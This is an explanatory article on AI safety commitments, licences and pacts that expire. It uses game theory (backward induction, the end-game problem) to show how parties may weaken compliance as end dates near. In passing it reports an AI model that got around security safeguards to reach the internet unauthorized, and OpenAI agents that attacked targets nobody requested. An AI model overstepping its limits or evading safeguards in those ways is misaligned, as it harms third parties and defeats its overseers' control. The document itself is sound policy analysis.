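# AI safety arrangements that expire, and how parties behave as the end date approaches

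## What it means for a safety arrangement to expire

An AI safety arrangement is a promise, rule, permission or agreement meant to make artificial intelligence less dangerous. For example, a company might promise to test a model before releasing it, a government might license a model for one year, or two companies might agree that neither will train a model larger than its current largest. Some arrangements have no planned end, but many, called *fixed-term arrangements*, stop at a set date or event unless the parties renew them.

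An arrangement's end date can affect how the parties behave long before it arrives. A company whose promise lapses in December can start planning in June for what it will do afterwards. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives reasons to think that planning ahead in this way can weaken the promise months before it ends.

### The parties

Much of the concern is about how developers deal with one another. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, compete for customers and staff, and each might slow down if it could count on its rivals to do the same. Dario Amodei, who runs one of these companies, Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He added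 that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

A developer and a government are less evenly matched, since the government can pass laws and impose fines, though it doesn't always use those powers. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves". Governments also make treaties with one another, and most of the long experience with end dates comes from those treaties.

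The most unusual arrangements are between humans and an AI system. For example, a developer might promise to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) if the model reports its own mistakes honestly. The developer can retrain, replace or delete the model, and the model cannot sue if the developer breaks its promise. Each side's conduct may still depend on what it expects the other to do later, so the question of how the parties behave near the end applies here too.

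### Date, condition, notice and will

An arrangement can end on a date, on a condition, on notice, or whenever one party likes.

The simplest way to make an arrangement expire is to set an end date. SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, was to last until 31 December 1985 unless a further agreement replaced it sooner. Drafters can also set a length of time. The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, was to last fifty years from its entry into force on 23 July 1952, and it expired on 23 July 2002. Both examples come from Kouroutakis (2022), *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament.

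An arrangement with an expiry condition ends when a specified event occurs. The TIR Convention, which governs the transport of goods across customs borders, ceases to have effect if it has fewer than five member states for twelve consecutive months. An AI pact might last until a developer outside it trains a more capable model than any member has. Kouroutakis points out that the parties may disagree about whether the condition has been met. Ranking models by capability is harder than counting member states, and a party that wants to leave has an incentive to favour a ranking that would end the pact.

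Under a notice rule, a party may leave only after giving warning. The investment agreement between the European Union and Singapore ends six months after one side tells the other that it wants to end it. For treaties without an exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, requires a party with a right to withdraw to give at least twelve months' notice. A separate article of the Convention, reproduced in *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020), allows a treaty to end at any time if all the parties consent.

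An arrangement can also end because one party chooses to end it. A company that has made a promise unilaterally can usually drop it as freely as it made it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several of Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and says that the company hopes to formalize them over time. One of them is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training run of its next model (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic chose the January date itself and could presumably change it.

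To predict how parties will behave, it helps to know when they learn which day will be the arrangement's last. If the arrangement has a fixed end date, they know from the start. If it ends by notice, they learn the date when someone gives notice, six or twelve months ahead. If it ends when a condition is met, the case falls somewhere in between, depending on how well they can foresee the event. If either side can leave at will, there is no last day that the parties can identify in advance, but the arrangement offers little assurance while it lasts.

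Drafters also set minimum terms, which can be mistaken for end dates. The Montreux Convention of 1936, on the passage of ships through the Turkish straits, was to remain in force for twenty years, but it did not lapse automatically after that. Kouroutakis therefore classes the provision as a duration clause, which guarantees a minimum term without setting a maximum.

### Expiry and deadline

A date in a safety arrangement can be either an *expiry*, when a duty stops, or a *deadline*, by which someone must have performed a duty. For example, "No training run above this size until 31 December" sets an expiry, while "Publish the test results by 31 December" sets a deadline.

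A treaty can include both an expiry and a deadline. START I, the 1991 agreement between Washington and Moscow to cut their nuclear arsenals, was to run for fifteen years, and it expired in December 2009. It also set a deadline for the parties to meet and consider an extension, no later than one year before the treaty was due to end.

Deadlines and expiry dates create opposite incentives. A party that has been putting off work tends to start as the deadline approaches, because the consequences of failing to perform are closer. As an arrangement nears its expiry, however, the time left for anyone to respond to a breach shrinks. We can therefore infer little about how people behave before expiries from findings about how they behave before deadlines.

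A waiting period is a simple example of a safety arrangement that expires. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. A waiting period with only a time limit ends on schedule even if testers haven't finished, so anyone who wants testing completed first has to add that as a condition.

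The *reversion point* of an arrangement is the state of affairs that applies if nobody renews it. A developer gains a freedom when a restraint lapses, but when a permission lapses, such as a one-year licence to offer a model to the public, it loses one and has to ask for it again. A developer that will need a new licence in January therefore has a reason to behave well in December that a developer under an expiring restraint may lack.

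### Two meanings of "sunset clause"

In public policy, a *sunset clause* ends a law or agreement at a set time unless someone renews it. The phrase spread in the United States in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal, when the campaign group Common Cause argued that laws with an end date would make government more accountable.

Investment lawyers use "sunset clause" to mean nearly the opposite. When two states sign a treaty protecting each other's investors, they usually agree that investments made while the treaty is in force will stay protected for some years after it ends. Letizia (2022), in *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses*, treats "sunset" and "survival" as two names for this device and stresses that it stops states from ending the protection immediately. Kouroutakis cites an OECD survey of 2,061 investment treaties in which 97 percent had such a clause, with fixed periods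 of 5 to 25 years.

Both usages of "sunset clause" apply to the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy investment. A state that gives notice remains a party for one more year, and must protect investments already in place for twenty years after that. Kouroutakis calls the twenty-year term a sunset clause because protection ends when it does, but investors care about the protection they have until then. It is clearer to keep "sunset clause" for a term that ends an arrangement and to call a term that keeps some obligations in force afterwards a *survival clause*. A pact can have both. For example, two developers might let their limit on training lapse in December but still owe each other access to their records for two more years.

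### Why anyone chooses an end date

Negotiating an agreement is slow and expensive, but parties may still give it an end date, partly because facts change. A limit on training that looks sensible this year may be pointless or harmful in two years, and the negotiators can't know in advance whether it will be. States seem to think about treaties this way. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested a random sample of international agreements and found that states use finite terms more when the future is more uncertain.

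The other reason is that a temporary agreement is easier to accept, and the realistic alternative may be no agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had not settled a full treaty on offensive nuclear weapons, so they accepted a five-year interim agreement and kept negotiating. When six European countries designed the Coal and Steel Community, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg delegates wanted its new central authority to hold its powers for a fixed period, and some feared that it would meddle in sensitive national matters.

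### A twelve-month pact

Suppose two developers, A and B, sign a twelve-month restraint pact under which neither will train a model above an agreed size. Every month, each developer decides whether to *keep* or *breach* the pact without knowing the other's choice. Both find out at the end of the month. This assumption is optimistic, since a real developer might hide a training run for longer. The points below stand for everything a developer cares about, including its revenue, its lead over the other and its wish to avoid an accident.

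| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaches** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

One month on its own is the *stage game*, and here it is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher began studying that game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). If B keeps, A gets 3 by keeping and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by breaching. A does better by breaching in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore breach and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had kept.

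Mutual breach is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. If A alone switched to keeping the arrangement, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual keeping is not a Nash equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to breach. A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and in this case both developers would do better if both kept the arrangement.

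The numbers are invented, and most of the argument depends only on their order. Each developer must do best by breaching alone, second best when both keep the arrangement, third best when both breach, and worst by keeping it while the other breaches. The size of the numbers matters only for comparing steady restraint with taking turns at breaching. Taking turns would give each developer an average of 2.5 points a month, less than the 3 each gets when both keep the arrangement, so steady restraint is the best outcome they can share.

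The two sides do not have to be alike. The reasoning does not compare A's points with B's, so it can apply to a government and a company, or to a developer and an AI system, if each ranks its own outcomes in this order. Both sides can end up breaching even if only one has this ranking. Suppose that A is honourable and would get only 2 points by breaching alone, so it prefers to keep the arrangement whenever B does. B still does better by breaching whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects B to breach, and it breaches too because it would rather have 1 point than 0.

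The pact is a *repeated game*, in which the parties play the same stage game twelve times and can react to what has happened so far. For example, A can make its conduct in April depend on B's conduct in March. A party's strategy is its full plan for what it would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur. If both developers keep the pact every month, each collects 36 points over the year, compared with 12 if both breach it every month.

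A Nash equilibrium can include plans that a party would not want to carry out. Suppose B plans to breach every month, whatever A does. A also plans to breach every month, except that if it ever keeps the pact twice, perhaps by mistake, it will keep it from then on. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, since the exception never applies and neither party can gain by changing its plan. But if A did keep the pact twice, following its plan would earn it 0 a month against B's breaches, when breaching would earn it 1. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such plans by requiring each party's plan to be a best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach, whatever came before. It therefore allows only threats and promises that a party would still want to carry out when the time came.

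A developer that breaches in month 3 gains 2 points at once, but loses 18 if the other responds by breaching for the remaining nine months. In month 12 the gain is still 2 points, and no months remain in which the other can retaliate. Each developer therefore has a reason to breach in the last month, and each can see that the other has the same reason. This weakening of the reasons to comply as a known last round approaches is called the *end-game problem*. An argument called backward induction extends it from month 12 back to month 1. On strict assumptions about the parties' rationality and their knowledge of each other, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to breach in all twelve months. People seldom meet those assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games with a fixed end, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in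 the final few rounds.

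## End dates in current AI commitments, licences and laws

The developers in the twelve-month pact know from the first day when it will end. As of December 2026, few real AI commitments have a known end date, and those that do run for days or weeks. The broader ones end on a condition that is hard to recognize, or last as long as the company behind them wants. In each case it helps to ask what a company can prepare while the commitment binds it, and what it can do the day after it ends.

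### A training run put off until January

Anthropic has put off pretraining until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei announced on 30 November that the delay would last "at least six weeks", in a statement reproduced on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic was to use the time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident had prompted the decision.

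The words "at least" make January the earliest start date, not a fixed one. Amodei also wrote that the next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic may be treating January as an estimate and waiting to start the run until it meets that standard, or it may start in January whether or not the work is finished. The passage includes no test that an outsider could use to tell which.

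The delay covers only one activity, so Anthropic can still design the next model, prepare its data, run smaller experiments and continue training its existing models. One LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious enough for someone to blow the whistle.

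Even if the six-week pause is genuine, it may not slow Anthropic much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues during the pause, so Anthropic recovers most of the lost time once the training run begins. For the same reason, Anthropic would gain little by cheating near the end. Starting the run a week early would bring forward the resulting AI model's capabilities by less than a week.

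Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Fixing the fault is an obvious condition for ending such a delay, but a precautionary delay has no such condition unless the company writes one.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

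Anthropic's other dated commitment concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage on the wait in full, including Amodei's description of it as an experiment.

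During the fortnight, Anthropic can test the new model, correct it and use it for safety research. It can also keep using its older models to improve capabilities. Its researchers can plan experiments to give the new model, then run them all on day 15.

A developer gains less from breaking a short waiting period the later it does so, so the temptation to break it on the final day is small. If Anthropic started using the model on the third day, it would gain twelve days of use, but if it started on the fourteenth, it would gain only one. In the twelve-month pact, by contrast, a breach is worth the same 2 points in every month, including the last.

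The wait would be easier to weaken through its definitions, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. A company that declared training complete while it was still refining the model could let the fortnight run out before the model was ready to use. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, but evaluators inside the company might. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, which Amodei's September essay calls the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

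Each fourteen-day wait ends on a date that Anthropic can work out in advance, and another begins with the next frontier model. The experiment as a whole has no announced end, and Anthropic can drop it. For anyone relying on the commitment, the end of the experiment is a bigger concern than the end of any one wait. Anthropic would be most tempted to drop the experiment when new models had become so useful for research that fourteen days without one was a serious loss.

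Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, made almost the same argument. Afterimage doesn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for a very minor gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. This is the end-game problem, though no document sets the end date. The last round comes when a system is so powerful that its owner no longer needs anyone's trust, and each company has its own private estimate of when that will be.

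Amodei's longer wait is meant for legislation. It would be "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Developers could prepare for its end as they could for the end of a voluntary wait, but less confidently, since the agency might extend it. They would also know that their rivals had to wait.

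Lifland projects that these waits would delay two milestones by weeks or months: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the first milestone would arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That projection assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. The total delay can exceed the length of a single wait when every new generation has to go through one.

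Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, uses a simpler method and estimates a longer total delay from the 14-day wait than Lifland does. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He calls this optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits and that six generations really are left. Lifland's figures are probably the better guide, since research with older models would continue during the waits.

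### Why slow down but not stop

Amodei explained in September why he had come to favour a slower pace. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

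Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

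In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He also considers six weeks a large concession, noting that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

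Amodei wants a year or two, but Anthropic's own measures seem to gain only days or weeks. He expects laws and coordination among companies to supply the rest. Häggström objects that Anthropic should not wait for them. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading the November essay he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

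RogerDearnaley, also commenting on LessWrong, defended Anthropic with a hypothetical example in which AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic reaches advanced AI first and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. In that case, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This conclusion depends on Anthropic being the safer developer and on the others continuing at the same speed if it stops. Häggström and other supporters of a unilateral stop hope that it would also alert people to the danger.

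Lifland disagrees more about how much time is needed. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Both Lifland and Amodei would make some restraint depend on what others do, but Lifland would pause first, while Amodei wants a guarantee before accepting the longer waits.

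Amodei calls his argument for acting alone on a small scale the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing people. Amodei says he asks new employees to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. If this works, a voluntary measure might continue past its end date, because a company that dropped it would find it harder to recruit.

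In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that Anthropic can lead other developers to raise their standards but doubts that the benefit is worth the harm. To have that influence, Anthropic must also stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, which makes the others move faster. He regards even Anthropic's own standards as woefully inadequate, and says the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That record matters for a commitment with no penalty attached, because readers have little other evidence of whether the company will keep it.

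### Commitments that last until regulation arrives

In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, and others joined later. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. The companies intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...".

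Commitments that last until regulation replaces them are a sensible arrangement. If it works as planned, companies have legal duties on the same subjects the day after the commitments end. Because those duties are stricter than the commitments, a company has no reason to look forward to the end date and little reason to behave worse as it approaches, though it may have a reason to lobby against the regulation.

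It is hard to tell when the 2023 commitments end, because the clause does not specify a country or who decides when its condition has been met. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Both overlap with the commitments on matters such as risk assessment and security, but neither covers all of them. The last commitment, for instance, is a pledge to help address challenges such as climate change and cancer.

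A company could argue that the commitments ended when the first of these laws took effect, that each commitment lapses when a law covers the same issue, or that all of them continue until there is a comprehensive federal law. Since the companies only stated what they "intend" to do, it would be hard to hold any of them to the strictest reading.

The commitments can also stop covering some new models without expiring. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to ones more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced model". If "current" means July 2023, nearly every important new model is covered. If the baseline is updated with each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best without having to test it or report on it under the commitments.

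### Promises that end when their maker changes its mind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities, had no planned end date either. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it issued a new version without the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

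The old promise lasted about 29 months, and nobody outside the company could have known in advance when it would end. One advantage was that rivals and regulators could not start discounting the promise as a known end date approached. But they also had no notice period in which to arrange a replacement, and the company faced no penalty for withdrawing.

In the new version, Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed if it has a significant lead over other developers. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. A competitor can therefore end the delay by catching up, and Anthropic can anticipate this by watching its rivals' releases and prepare to restart. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, which creates a conflict of interest because a smaller estimate would release it from the commitment.

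Amodei's November essay makes a broader promise that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". The trigger is a belief held by the company's leaders. Outsiders can ask about that belief but can't observe it, and the leaders stand to lose a great deal of money if they change their minds.

### An accord with deadlines but no end date

President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Under the accord, companies should have four layers of control: monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

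The accord set no dates for these commitments. In December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company is to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
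| Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All five are deadlines for doing something, not dates on which an obligation expires. They give a company a reason to act before the end of December but little guidance on what to do afterwards. Stan points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then delay giving the auditor anything to examine.

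The accord also does not end when regulation arrives, whereas the 2023 commitments were meant to. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to them regardless. He also reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories have no end date to plan around, but they know that the president's term ends in January 2029. If the companies comply mainly because this administration is watching, that date could serve as an unofficial end date. The next president might keep the task force, replace it or lose interest, and the companies will have a better idea of which is likely after the November 2028 election.

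### Licences, waivers and laws that repeal themselves

No jurisdiction is known to issue fixed-term licences to deploy frontier models. American states' frontier AI laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. China comes closer to a licensing system. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, but the rules set no expiry date for registrations.

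Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Ortutay reports that Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Permission would depend on meeting that condition and would have no fixed term. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

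The European Union's AI Act requires some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, to have a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the assessor can extend it only after reassessing the system. A provider that wants to keep its system on the market therefore has to be ready for another assessment before the certificate expires. The Act has no similar certificate for frontier models themselves.

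The other time-limited permissions are mostly exemptions. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a product for a limited period under a regulator's supervision, often with some relief from the usual rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which can reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before the state penalizes it. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reporting duties. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it once for up to twelve more.

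During the first year, the company has good reason to comply because it will want the extension. It no longer has that reason in the second year, but it may still want a permanent change in the law, and a record of harm would not help its case. It can also use the time to bring its product into line with the ordinary rules, which will apply in full when the agreement ends.

Utah legislators first set the statute to repeal itself in May 2025, but before then they moved the repeal to July 2027. A company that signs a twelve-month agreement less than a year before a repeal date has to consider whether the agreement can continue after the law it depends on is repealed, and guess whether the legislature will move the date again.

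The SANDBOX Act, a federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow much longer exemptions. Companies could apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hold back their AI products, and could renew them for a total of up to ten years. A company would risk losing its waiver at each of four renewals, and would have a further renewal to protect until the last two years. Ten years is also long enough for a business to come to depend on an exemption, which would make it hard for a regulator to refuse even the first renewal.

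The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to set up sandboxes where companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time before putting them on the market. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage it causes to others. When the company leaves, the authority gives it a report on what it did and learned, which it can use to show that its product complies with the law. The company needs this report most when its protection ends, so it has a reason to cooperate until then.

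## How a known end date undoes cooperation

A company in a European sandbox still needs a report from the authority on its last day there. The developers in the twelve-month pact need nothing from each other after month 12, so neither has much reason to cooperate in that month. *Backward induction*, which means solving a game from its last round back to its first, shows how this can undo cooperation in all twelve months.

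### From month 12 back to month 1

At the start of month 12, the developers can't change the points they earned in the first eleven months. Only one round of the stage game remains, and a developer always scores more in it by breaching. Both therefore breach in month 12, no matter how often they kept the pact before.

In month 11, each developer can work out that both will breach the following month and get 1 point each. A developer's total for the rest of the pact is therefore its month 11 payoff from the original table plus that point, whatever the two choose in month 11.

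| Points from months 11 and 12 | B keeps in month 11 | B breaches in month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps in month 11** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A breaches in month 11** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Breaching is still better for A, by 2 points if B keeps the pact and by 1 if B breaches. A could threaten to breach in month 12 if B breaches now, but B expects A to breach then anyway. A could also promise to keep the pact in month 12 if B keeps it now, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise.

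The same step works for any earlier month. Suppose both developers will breach in every later month, whatever they do now. If five months remain after this one, each developer will collect 5 points in those months. Adding 5 to every entry in the table doesn't change which choice is better, so both breach this month too. Since both breach in month 12, they breach in month 11, and therefore in month 10, and so on back to month 1.

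This proves that constant breach is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 2006) shows that it is also the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium, so threats that a developer would not want to carry out don't help either. If a pair of plans has anyone keeping the pact, there must be a last month in which someone does. A developer that keeps the pact in that month could instead breach it then and in every later month. It would gain 1 or 2 points immediately and lose nothing later, because the other developer was going to breach in all the later months anyway.

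But whether constant breach is A's best reply depends on B's plan. Suppose B will keep the pact until A breaches, and then breach every month after that. A gets 16 points by breaching from the start, but 38 by keeping the pact for eleven months and breaching in the twelfth. A breaches in month 1 only if it expects B to conclude that it should breach every month too.

### What the theorem assumes

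The general result is a theorem about repeated games. Suppose players repeat a game a known, finite number of times and see the result of each round before the next begins. If a single round has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that equilibrium in every round. This holds for any finite number of rounds, so a pact of 1,200 months would unravel just as a pact of 12 months would.

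For cooperation to unravel, the last round has to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both parties know when it is, both know that the other knows, and so on. If A knows that the pact will stop in month 12 but thinks that B expects a renewal, A may keep the pact in month 11 because it expects B to reward good conduct in month 12.

An upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to undo cooperation, even if the parties don't know the exact end date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Suppose a pact ends when an outsider trains a better model, and in month 12 at the latest. The developers know that they would breach in month 12 if they reached it, so they would breach in month 11 if they reached that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. The Encyclopedia's deliberately absurd example is a shopkeeper who makes at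 most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years. The shopkeeper can't serve a customer more than a trillion times, so by this reasoning the two should cheat each other today. Rasmusen contrasts a fixed limit with a constant chance of ending each round, which leaves no last round to reason back from.

The theorem's usual justification also requires common knowledge that both parties are rational, meaning that each does what it expects will earn it the most points. In month 12, each developer only needs to be rational, since breaching is better whatever the other does. In month 11, A must also know that B is rational, because it needs to predict what B will do in month 12. In month 10, A must know that B knows that A is rational. Each earlier month adds another level of knowledge, so month 1 requires eleven. The Encyclopedia notes that even a slight doubt about the other party's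 rationality, or a belief that the other has such doubts, can make cooperation rational.

The argument requires the stage game to have a single equilibrium because that fixes what happens in the last month. Suppose instead that each developer would get only 2 points by breaching alone, perhaps because it thinks racing ahead is dangerous even for the winner. Then it is an equilibrium for both to keep the pact, at 3 points each, and also for both to breach it. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If each developer trusts the other to keep the pact in month 12, both can keep it, and the unravelling need not start. An earlier example showed that the pact still fails if only one developer has these preferences.

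The last assumption is that nothing outside the pact depends on what the parties do in it. Suppose a developer that breaches in any month loses 2.5 points elsewhere, perhaps because it forfeits a bond. Keeping the pact now brings more than breaching, whatever the other developer does: 3 points rather than 2.5 if the other keeps it, and 0 rather than −1.5 if the other breaches. Both developers therefore keep the pact in every month, including the last.

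A penalty like this has to cover the whole term. If it applied only in month 12, both developers would keep the pact that month regardless of what happened in month 11. Neither could then use month 12 to reward or punish conduct in month 11, so both would breach in month 11 and every earlier month.

### A regulator with twenty licensees

Unravelling can also happen when only one party is present in every round. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 with a story about a chain store, which *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out in full. The store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or fight a price war that hurts them both.

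The game also describes a regulator with 20 licensees, who choose in turn whether to comply with their licences. If a licensee breaches its licence, the regulator can let the breach pass or enforce the licence through a long, costly court case. The payoffs below come from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981).

| What happens | Competitor or licensee gets | Store or regulator gets |
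|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out, or licensee complies | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters and store gives way, or licensee breaches and regulator lets it pass | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters and store fights, or licensee breaches and regulator enforces | 0 | 0 |

If the twentieth licensee breaches, the regulator gets 2 points by letting it pass and 0 by enforcing. It has no later licensees to deter, so it lets the breach pass. The twentieth licensee foresees this and breaches. Because the twentieth will breach whatever happens, enforcing against the nineteenth would deter no one, and the nineteenth can see this and breaches too. By the same reasoning all 20 breach, and the regulator finishes with 40 points instead of the 100 it would have had if everyone had complied.

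The regulator would like to announce that it will enforce every licence. If everyone believed this, everyone would comply. Rasmusen points out that the corresponding strategies in the chain-store game, where the store always fights and rivals never enter, form a Nash equilibrium. They are not subgame perfect, because the store would not want to fight if a rival entered town 20. Unravelling in the chain-store game therefore depends on ruling out empty threats, whereas the pact unravels even if the parties may make them.

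Selten found deterrence more plausible than the result he had proved. Trockel imagines that the store has fought the first seven competitors. Backward induction implies that it will give way to the eighth, but the eighth may instead judge by how the store has behaved so far. If competitors 8 to 16 all stay out, the store earns 45 points from those nine towns, more than the 40 it would have earned by giving way in all 20.

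A regulator whose statute expires on a set date is in a similar position. Utah's is due to expire in July 2027, although its licensees may expect the legislature to extend it again. Adding another 20 licensees would not help, since the argument works for any number, but making enforcement worth more to the regulator would. If enforcing were worth 3 points, perhaps because fines covered its costs, the regulator would enforce even against the last licensee. That licensee would therefore comply, and so would the other 19.

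### Evidence that the theory rules out

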